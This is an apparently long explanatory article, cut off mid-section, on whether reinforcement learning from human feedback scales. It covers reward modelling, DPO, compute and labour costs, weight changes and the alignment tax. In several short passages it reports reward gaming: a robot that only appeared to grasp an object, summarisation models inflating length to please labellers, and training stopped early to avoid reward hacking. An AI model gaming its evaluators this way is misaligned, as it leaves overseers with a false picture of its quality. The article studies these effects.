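# Does RLHF scale? Improving large AI models with human feedback instead of retraining them

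## What RLHF is, and the two claims about its scalability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. People compare outputs and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict those choices, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT and credited RLHF in the announcement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models since trained with it.

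One practical argument for RLHF is that it adjusts an existing model instead of repeating the first stage of training, which usually takes most of the computing power. If these adjustments can change the model enough, a developer can keep improving it and put off paying for a new one. This also depends on people being able to tell better outputs from worse ones, which is less certain once models do work that those people could not do themselves.

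### From base model to assistant

The expensive first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, completed the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training after pretraining, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models had the fact, but the further training changed how the model responded to a question.

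Researchers call all training after pretraining post-training. Retraining from scratch means running pretraining again to get a new base model.

The standard form of RLHF has three steps and is modelled on InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with supervised fine-tuning. They hired about 40 contractors, or labellers, to write good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers using about 13,000 prompts. This step uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but every example is a request and a reply.

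In the second step, each labeller ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model with its final layer replaced so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

Reinforcement learning is the third step. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and produces a complete answer, which the reward model scores. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The roughly 31,000 prompts for this step had no human labels. Because the reward model scores answers in place of the labellers, the policy can train on far more answers than anyone could read. Developers can then repeat the process by collecting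 new comparisons of the current policy's outputs and training a new reward model and a new policy.

A labeller who ranks answers only has to recognise a good one, not write it as a demonstration would require. Lambert also notes that fine-tuning on demonstrations adjusts the model one token at a time towards a fixed text, whereas RLHF works on the whole response and also shows the model which responses to avoid.

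### How comparisons become a training signal

Labellers choose between answers and never assign the scores that the reward model has to produce. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is e raised to its score r, the formula becomes

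P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and x is the prompt. Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 3.1 and answer B at 1.1. The gap is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that labellers will choose A 88 times in 100. A gap of 1 would give 73 in 100 and a gap of 0 an even split. Scores of 103.1 and 101.1 would give the same 88, because only the difference matters; a reward has no natural zero.

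Training fits the scores to the choices that labellers made. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

−log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected)).

In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the labeller chose A. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 2.13, and the resulting update raises B's score and lowers A's. Over many comparisons, the scores settle where they best predict the whole set of choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. They also allowed for human error, which the plain formula does not, by assuming that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 88% prediction to 84% and keeps any prediction from exceeding 95%, however wide the gap in scores.

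With a reward model in hand, the third step looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of its starting model, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this movement. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards outputs unlike any that the labellers compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Training would then raise the score while true quality fell, which is called overoptimisation. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

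*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to this objective. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the two answers from before are the only ones possible, and the starting model produces the better one, A, 10% of the time, then with β at 1 the reward gap of 2 raises that to 45%. With β at 0.5 the figure is 86%, and with β at 2 it is 23%. The result depends on the starting model as much as on the reward, and an answer with zero probability under the starting model still has zero probability under the best policy.

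Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution in reverse. Any policy implies a reward for each answer, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of that answer and the starting model's, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the shared term cancels and the policy can train directly on the labellers' comparisons, without a separate reward model.

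### The backflip experiment

Modern RLHF predates its use on language models. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it or express it as a formula. Their agents controlled simulated robots and played Atari video games. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. A reward predictor learned from these choices while the agent trained on the predicted reward.

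In the best-known result, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to backflip, land upright and repeat after about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the task as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and the robot trained on it did flip, though by their own account a lot less elegantly. DeepMind (2017) announced that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was enough in some cases, but the researchers themselves judged the backflip, and the evidence of success is a video.

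Standard tasks allowed a more rigorous test because they had a true reward, which the researchers could hide from the agent and later use to measure its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, although each result with human feedback comes from a single run. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat the reinforcement-learning baseline that used the game's own score, because the judges gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate.

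They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. In Pong this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on without end. The reward predictor had learned from early, clumsy play and captured only part of the goal. This gives developers a reason to repeat the cycle of comparison and training, which makes feedback a recurring expense.

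In the experiment, learning a reward from human choices cut the need for human input by a factor of roughly 1,000 compared with having a person score everything. The experiment could not show whether feedback saves the cost of training a new model, because the agents started from random behaviour rather than from an existing model. Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost of an Atari run at about $25, less than the $36 or so that 5,000 labels would have cost at the US minimum wage.

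### Two claims about scale

When people say that RLHF scales, they may mean either of two things.

The improvement claim is that feedback can improve an existing model enough, and cheaply enough, that its developer doesn't need to retrain it from scratch. The judgement claim is that human judgement remains an adequate training signal as models become more capable.

Early results support the improvement claim. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the feedback stages took little compute compared with GPT-3's pretraining. At equal size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples to put it into an instruction-following mode, so part of the gap came from the base model not attempting the task. OpenAI's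 *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports a similar result for summaries: a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model that had only supervised training.

Whether such gains can replace retraining is a separate question from how much they cost. Lambert describes post-training as mostly drawing out abilities that the base model already has. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 in the second version, which updated only the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. On this view, feedback can improve a model a lot, but only up to a limit set by pretraining. Lambert expects the view to hold only for light post-training, and not for frontier models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

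Gains like OLMoE's are also hard to credit to human feedback alone, because post-training now combines several methods. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change. In 2022 and 2023 the recipe was InstructGPT's single pipeline. In 2024 open recipes added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as comparing the output with a known answer. By 2025 the main component was large-scale training of this kind on reasoning problems, and in 2026 developers have begun training many specialist models and merging them into one. An improvement after post-training is therefore evidence about RLHF only where someone has separated its contribution from that of the other methods.

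The judgement claim allows for some labeller error. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and the training still worked, because random errors tend to cancel over thousands of choices. Errors that labellers share do not cancel, and a reward model fits them as readily as it fits good judgement, because the Bradley-Terry loss does not distinguish between the two. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2017 post that the algorithm's performance is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition", and one robot learned to look as if it were grasping an object when it was not. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

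Either claim can hold while the other fails. OpenAI's summarisation models are a mild case of efficient training on a flawed signal. The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write summaries of the greatest length allowed. The training worked as designed, but when the researchers controlled for length, the measured preference for the models' summaries shrank, so some of the apparent gain in quality was a gain in length. If labellers both supply the training signal and judge the result, a model that learns their shared biases will appear to improve. Ouyang and colleagues brought in new labellers who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labellers. That rules out overfitting to particular individuals, but the test would not detect a bias common to both groups.

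In the reverse case, the judge is reliable but the model rarely produces a good answer. Suppose a mathematician always recognises a correct proof, and a model produces one once in a million attempts. A few thousand sampled answers will almost certainly contain no correct proof for the mathematician to prefer. Even a reward model that somehow scored correct proofs properly would need to place them almost 14 points above the other answers, with β at 1, to give the model even odds of producing one. More feedback of the same quality would do little to improve this model. Its developer would need another source of correct proofs or a better base model.

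## What feedback training costs compared with pretraining

When a base model already produces good answers some of the time, the case for feedback rests largely on how little compute it takes. The original figures come from InstructGPT, for which Ouyang and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 arithmetic operations a second for a day. Pretraining the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning then took 4.9, or 0.13% of pretraining, and the reinforcement learning stage took 60, or 1.65%. OpenAI could have run both stages 56 times with the compute it used for pretraining.

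These costs are for single final runs. The researchers also trained smaller versions and tried five learning rates for the largest supervised model. They wrote that the whole project, including experiments and data collection, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

### What InstructGPT got for the money

People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, and this result is more useful for comparing compute than InstructGPT's 85% preference rate (give or take 3 points) at equal size. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters, and the small model needed only about 27 petaflop/s-days. Its feedback training also relied on a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose own pretraining would add about 125 petaflop/s-days. The total is about 4% of the compute used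 to pretrain the large model. The small model also uses far less compute for each answer.

The choice of data mattered as well as the method. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, although InstructGPT was trained on far fewer labelled prompts.

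The researchers concluded that improving the alignment of existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution". Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of their prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Most prompts came from people trying earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers ran a second test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. Both tests used prompts from OpenAI's own customers. Feedback training also lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard benchmarks, a loss known as the alignment tax.

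### Measuring the gain in units of pretraining

A preference rate cannot be compared directly with the cost of compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement without it.

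The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p.
2. Add the technique to a model trained with the same compute and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a fine-tuned model performs as well as a plain model that took five times the compute, the gain is 5. The comparison assumes that both models use their compute optimally, meaning no other balance of model size and data would have reached the same performance with less compute.

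In practice, researchers rarely have enough models to find C′ exactly. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and mostly derived lower bounds from published results. If a small model with the technique beats a larger model without it, the gain is at least the larger model's compute divided by the small model's. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much compute as pretraining.

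InstructGPT's estimated gain was far larger, based on how often labellers preferred each model to a fixed baseline. Supervised fine-tuning improved on GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt by more than making the model 30 times larger did. RLHF then improved on supervised fine-tuning by more than making the model 130 times larger did. Multiplied together, these gains in following instructions are equivalent to making the model more than 3,900 times larger. The gain was equivalent to more than a 130-fold increase in size on two summarisation datasets and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives truthful answers. There was no gain on many other language benchmarks.

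Taken literally, the figure of 3,900 means that feedback made the 1.3-billion-parameter model as good at following instructions as a plain GPT-3 with 5 trillion parameters, but nobody had trained such a model to check. The figure comes from multiplying two separate comparisons, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that techniques used together usually achieve much less than the product of their individual gains. They also call the preference measure overly optimistic, because the reinforcement learning was designed to increase labeller preference.

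The baseline is another problem, because if extra pretraining does little for a task, C′ becomes enormous and even a modest improvement looks like a huge gain. Instruction following is close to this case, since a larger base model still just continues text. The estimate is therefore good evidence that pretraining is an inefficient way to get a model to follow instructions, but weak evidence that feedback can replace pretraining for anything else. The benchmarks with no gain are evidence against it, since a developer who wanted higher scores on them would have needed something other than this kind of feedback.

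### Why two estimates of InstructGPT's cost differ

Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's training used about 0.31% as much compute as pretraining, while the figures from OpenAI's researchers add up to 1.8%. The estimates differ because they count different things.

The lower estimate is based on token counts. Supervised fine-tuning went through about 13,000 demonstrations 16 times. Assuming each was 2,048 tokens long, the most the model could process, that makes 426 million tokens, or 0.14% of the 300 billion used in pretraining, close to OpenAI's figure of 0.13%. Reinforcement learning used 256,000 episodes, each a prompt and an answer. At the same assumed length, that makes 524 million tokens, or 0.17%. OpenAI's figure for this stage is almost ten times higher.

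A count of training tokens leaves out the compute used to generate them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses a standard approximation: for a model with N parameters, training takes about 6N operations per token and generation takes about 2N. Pretraining uses existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model has to generate each answer before training on it, which brings the total to about 8N operations per token. This is a third more than pretraining, far too small an increase to explain a tenfold gap.

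Most of the gap probably comes from ordinary pretraining text. To limit the alignment tax, Ouyang and colleagues mixed this text into reinforcement learning, with eight examples for every episode. If those examples were also 2,048 tokens long, training on them would take about 51 petaflop/s-days. Training on the model's own answers would take another 6.4 and generating them 2.1, for a total of 59.5, compared with the reported 60. This estimate assumes the text lengths and omits smaller items, such as the reward model's scoring. If it is right, about six-sevenths of the compute in the RLHF stage was used to preserve existing abilities, and learning from the reward model used only about 0.23% as much compute as pretraining.

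A single total can therefore hide large differences in how compute is used. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides reinforcement learning compute into generating answers, updating the model and scoring answers. When the total is fixed, using more for one of these leaves less for the others. A larger model also needs more compute per token, which leaves room for fewer answers or updates. Scoring can take substantial compute too. The developers of Thomson 1 kept 32 GPUs running throughout each reinforcement learning stage so that a language model could judge the outputs (*Thomson*, 2026).

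### How the share has grown

Later models have used much more compute for training after pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining.

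R1-Zero was a step towards DeepSeek-R1, a model with more readable answers and broader abilities. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, creating data for supervised fine-tuning took 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 hours comes to $294,000. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives DeepSeek-V3's reported cost as 2.8 million GPU-hours and $5.6 million, so these three steps cost about 5% as much as V3. As with InstructGPT, the R1 total leaves out earlier work, here experiments on a smaller model.

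DeepSeek raised the post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 to more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. The last column of the table shows how many times a developer could do each kind of training with the compute of one pretraining run.

| Model | Training counted | Cost relative to pretraining | Repeats for the cost of one pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | 1.8% | 56 |
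| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Reinforcement learning | 3.75% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | All stages, including R1-Zero | about 5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | All post-training | over 10% | fewer than 10 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because InstructGPT's figure is in arithmetic operations, while those for R1-Zero and R1 are in hours of chip time. Reinforcement learning can leave chips idle while they wait for answers, which adds hours without adding operations. Even so, the differences are large enough to show the direction of change.

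Figures for other leading models are less complete. Khatri and colleagues report that compute for reinforcement learning rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, with a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. These increases alone don't show how much compute reinforcement learning used relative to pretraining. If pretraining compute stayed the same, a tenfold rise could take reinforcement learning from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, or from 10% to 100%.

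Experiments on small models suggest that the share could keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked for the best split of a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. As a percentage of pretraining compute, the measure used in the table, it rose from 25% to 39%. The larger model is about a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-V3, so these percentages may not carry over to leading models. Results also changed little when the split was slightly off the best one, so the exact shares are less certain than the upward trend.

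### How much of the growth is human feedback

Most of this new compute goes into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not RLHF. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers use verifiable rewards for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and code.

R1-Zero used no human preferences in its rewards. Its training rewarded maths answers that matched the known solution, code that passed tests, and responses in the required format. Khatri and colleagues' main run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, also used maths problems with checkable answers. It went through the same roughly 50,000 problems several times, so the researchers could increase compute without paying people to judge more outputs.

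DeepSeek used preferences only briefly in training R1. The second stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 used rewards from a preference model, alongside automatic checks. R1-Zero's training averaged about 10 GPU-hours per step. At that rate, 400 steps would take about 4,000 GPU-hours, or 0.14% of the compute used to train V3. This estimate is rough, since the steps may have differed in length, but it is of the same order as the compute InstructGPT used to learn from its reward model.

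*DeepSeek-R1* reports that training on the preference reward stopped at 400 steps because longer training could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Compute was cheap enough to allow many more steps.

R1 is only one model, though the change in methods that Lambert and Timbers describe fits the same pattern. The rising cost of post-training is therefore a poor measure of the cost of RLHF. In the two cases where a breakdown is possible, learning from preferences took a small fraction of 1% of pretraining compute. By that measure, RLHF still improves models with little compute, but only in what preferences can teach. A developer who wants the gains in mathematics and code that R1-Zero made needs a much longer training run.

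### The human side of the bill

Compute figures leave out the work of the people who provide feedback, and Davidson and colleagues did not estimate what that labour costs. In one technique they surveyed, Lightman and colleagues had people check each step of a model's solutions to maths problems, then used the results to train a second model to pick out correct solutions. The fine-tuning took about 0.001% of pretraining compute and had a compute-equivalent gain of about 8, but it also required 800,000 human labels. At five seconds per label, that is more than 1,100 hours of work, and judging a step in a difficult proof can take much longer.

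Ouyang and colleagues kept labour costs down in several ways. Labellers ranked several answers at once, so the 33,000 training prompts yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairwise comparisons. Comparisons from a single ranking overlap heavily, so they contain less information than the same number of independent judgements. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor judge each set of answers, which made it harder to see where people disagreed. They also generally told labellers to skip tasks that required expertise the labellers lacked.

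A developer who wants to improve a model at specialist work can't skip such tasks. A label costs roughly the time it takes multiplied by the labeller's hourly pay, and both rise with difficulty. The Atari labels cost less than a cent each because they took little time and the labellers' pay was low.

For a larger project, if a generalist takes ten minutes to rank the answers to one prompt and costs $15 an hour, rankings for 33,000 prompts would take 5,500 hours and cost about $83,000. If the answers are long technical documents, and a specialist needs an hour for each prompt and costs $100 an hour, the same number of prompts would cost $3.3 million. That is 11 times the compute bill for everything from R1-Zero to R1 and more than half of the reported cost of V3. These times and wages are only illustrative, but they show how a method that needs little compute can still have a large labour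 bill, which cheaper chips would not reduce.

Developers can avoid some of this expense by having models judge answers. For R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order so that their position would not bias the result. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in average score. This replaces hours of human work with a small amount of compute, but makes the reward depend on how well V3 judges.

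## What feedback training changes inside a model and what it leaves in place

By the estimate above, InstructGPT learned from its reward model with about 0.23% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Training this short can't rebuild what a model knows. It mostly changes which of the model's existing abilities appear in its answers, and it changes the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, very little. A developer who uses feedback repeatedly needs to know whether each round damages other abilities, and whether it removes a fault or only hides it in the situations that someone tested.

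### How small shifts in probability change behaviour

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small shifts compound. If training makes every token of a 200-token answer 1% more probable (from 50% to 50.5%, for example), the whole answer becomes 1.01^200, or about 7.3, times as probable.

Early tokens in a response have extra influence because all the later ones depend on them. If training makes the model more likely to start with an answer than with another question, the model can complete that answer using knowledge from pretraining.

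The results Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT fit Lambert's view that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities, whether or not longer training can also add new ones. Code and languages other than English were very rare in InstructGPT's fine-tuning data, yet it could summarise and answer questions about code, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting. InstructGPT seems to have learned a general habit of following instructions from the feedback, which then applied to skills the labellers had barely covered. On tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

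### How much information a reward contains

*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025) estimates how much a model can learn from rewards, and uses the answer to predict how many weights the training needs. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For each weight matrix W, the model uses

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a constant and B and A are two thin matrices. A W with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries. At rank 1, the smallest possible size, B is a single column and A a single row, so the addition has only 8,192 numbers to train.

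The information argument applies to policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO. Each update is the product of two parts. One is the direction to move the weights to make the sampled answer more probable. The other is the advantage, a single number for how much better the answer scored than expected. Only the advantage depends on the reward, so the model can learn no more about the reward from an episode than that number contains, which is about one bit if answers are scored only as right or wrong. A supervised example provides information with every token, so when answers run to thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning provides roughly 1,000 times less information per token.

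Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the model could learn at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA, the smallest version, has 3 million trainable numbers for this model. Earlier research had found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which gives rank-1 LoRA a capacity of about 6 million bits. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion weights. LoRA also matched full training on a larger, harder set of problems with another base model, Qwen3 8B, and with both methods the model began to check its work and backtrack from mistakes.

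By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. Thinking Machines predict that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce the model's results, but they did not test this.

A similar calculation gives an upper limit on the information in human feedback. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of nine contains at most 18.5 bits. Even if InstructGPT's labellers had ranked nine answers for each of the 33,000 prompts, they would have supplied no more than 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of pretraining text contained roughly half a million times as much information, by Thinking Machines' rule of thumb of about one bit per token.

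Pretraining also uses much more of a model's capacity. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses rough figures for GPT-4 to estimate that the model had about 3 bits of capacity per token of training data. In the maths experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had about 400,000 bits of capacity, at 16 bits per weight, for each bit it could learn from the rewards.

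These counts measure the amount of information but not its value, since a few bits that determine whether a model answers questions or continues them can change almost every response. Thinking Machines also warns that the estimate of one bit per episode may apply only to policy-gradient methods, and a reward model's finely graded scores can contain more information than a right-or-wrong mark. The count is also an upper limit. If the starting model never earns a reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, no matter how many episodes it runs.

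LoRA fell behind full training on supervised datasets too large for its capacity. Training a small set of added weights is enough to change how a model uses its existing knowledge, but teaching it a large body of new facts requires training more weights on data that contains far more information than rewards provide.

### How many weights change, and where

Reinforcement learning appears to leave most of a model's weights unchanged, even when training is free to change all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of weights unchanged, including 86% in R1-Zero after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DPO, which trains on preferences, left 81% unchanged in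 the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and 95% in the 70-billion-parameter version.

The changed weights were spread across almost every layer. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run, allowing only those weights to change, and got nearly the same model. It averaged 41.9 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 40.3 for the model from full training.

Later measurements point to rounding as the reason most weights appear unchanged, rather than to reinforcement learning finding a small part of the network and working only there. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculated the effect at a typical learning rate of 0.000003, which is also roughly how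 far one step moves a weight. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its bfloat16 value changes, which takes around 26 steps in the same direction. In their experiments, each training step computed a change for about 99% of the weights, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value from one step to the next.

The number of weights that stay unchanged depends heavily on the precision of the number format. *SparseRL-Sync* measured a 30-billion-parameter model and found few unchanged weights in a 32-bit format, many more in bfloat16 and the most in an 8-bit format.

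In all five training set-ups that *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) covers, the unchanged weights appeared when the software converted the update to a less precise number format. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal repeated their training in 32-bit precision and got models that performed identically but had almost no unchanged weights.

Rounding does not explain the whole difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the changed weights again, using a test that scales with the size of each weight. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning 0.6% to 18.8%. They also compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights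 overlapped more than chance would predict, so the starting model partly determines where the changes fall. The changes tended to fall outside the weights that contribute most to each matrix's main directions, whereas supervised fine-tuning did alter those weights. All of the reinforcement learning runs used verifiable rewards, so the pattern may not hold for RLHF.

The source of the training text seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. Mukherjee and colleagues found large differences within both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, depending on whether the text resembled what the model would already write:

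| Training | Text the model learned from | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Its own answers, filtered for quality | 91% |
| DPO, Tülu 3 8B | Similar to its own answers, after earlier fine-tuning | 81% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | Unlike its own answers | 7% |
| DPO, Zephyr 7B | Unlike its own answers | under 8% |

A model already gives its own answers a fairly high probability, so learning from them takes only small adjustments. Between 69% and 70% of the weights stayed unchanged, with or without the KL penalty and the limit on update size.

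Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the weight changes had nearly the highest possible rank, which seems to conflict with the success of rank-1 LoRA. Both results can hold because many different weight changes produce the same behaviour. Full training spreads small changes throughout the model, while rank-1 LoRA restricts them to rank 1, yet both make the model equally good at maths. The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed or what it has lost.

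### The alignment tax and its repair

Ouyang and colleagues found an alignment tax in InstructGPT. Feedback training made the model worse at the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, at HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and at translating French to English. The reward model scored answers to customers' prompts, so a policy could get worse at these other tasks without losing any reward. The KL penalty protected these skills only indirectly, since it too applied to just the prompts used in training.

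The researchers' repair was to add a third term to the training objective:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model) + γ × expected log-probability of pretraining text.

The coefficient γ sets how much weight training gives to predicting ordinary text. Adding this text greatly reduced the performance losses without lowering labellers' preference for the model, though Ouyang and colleagues still report minimal losses. Training on the added text probably took most of the compute in the RLHF stage.

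*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) applied the same two tools to supervised fine-tuning, mixing in text similar to the models' pretraining data and adding a KL penalty. It tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. With a weak penalty, the models learned the new task as well as under standard fine-tuning and lost less than a seventh as much of their earlier ability. A penalty ten times stronger almost eliminated the losses, but the models learned slightly less. A developer can therefore choose how much alignment tax to accept, though reducing it takes more compute or slows progress on the new task.

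### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during new training. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much of it reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning cause when both reach the same level on a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward depended only on success or failure, with no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then measured the language models' earlier abilities on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming.

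The models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier ability as their accuracy on the new task rose. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses of earlier ability. The difference was largest in maths, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on other tasks.

To find out why, the researchers needed a task small enough to train to completion many times. They used a small network that had learned to label handwritten digits as even or odd and to recognise items of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The network's output for each digit image was a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit.

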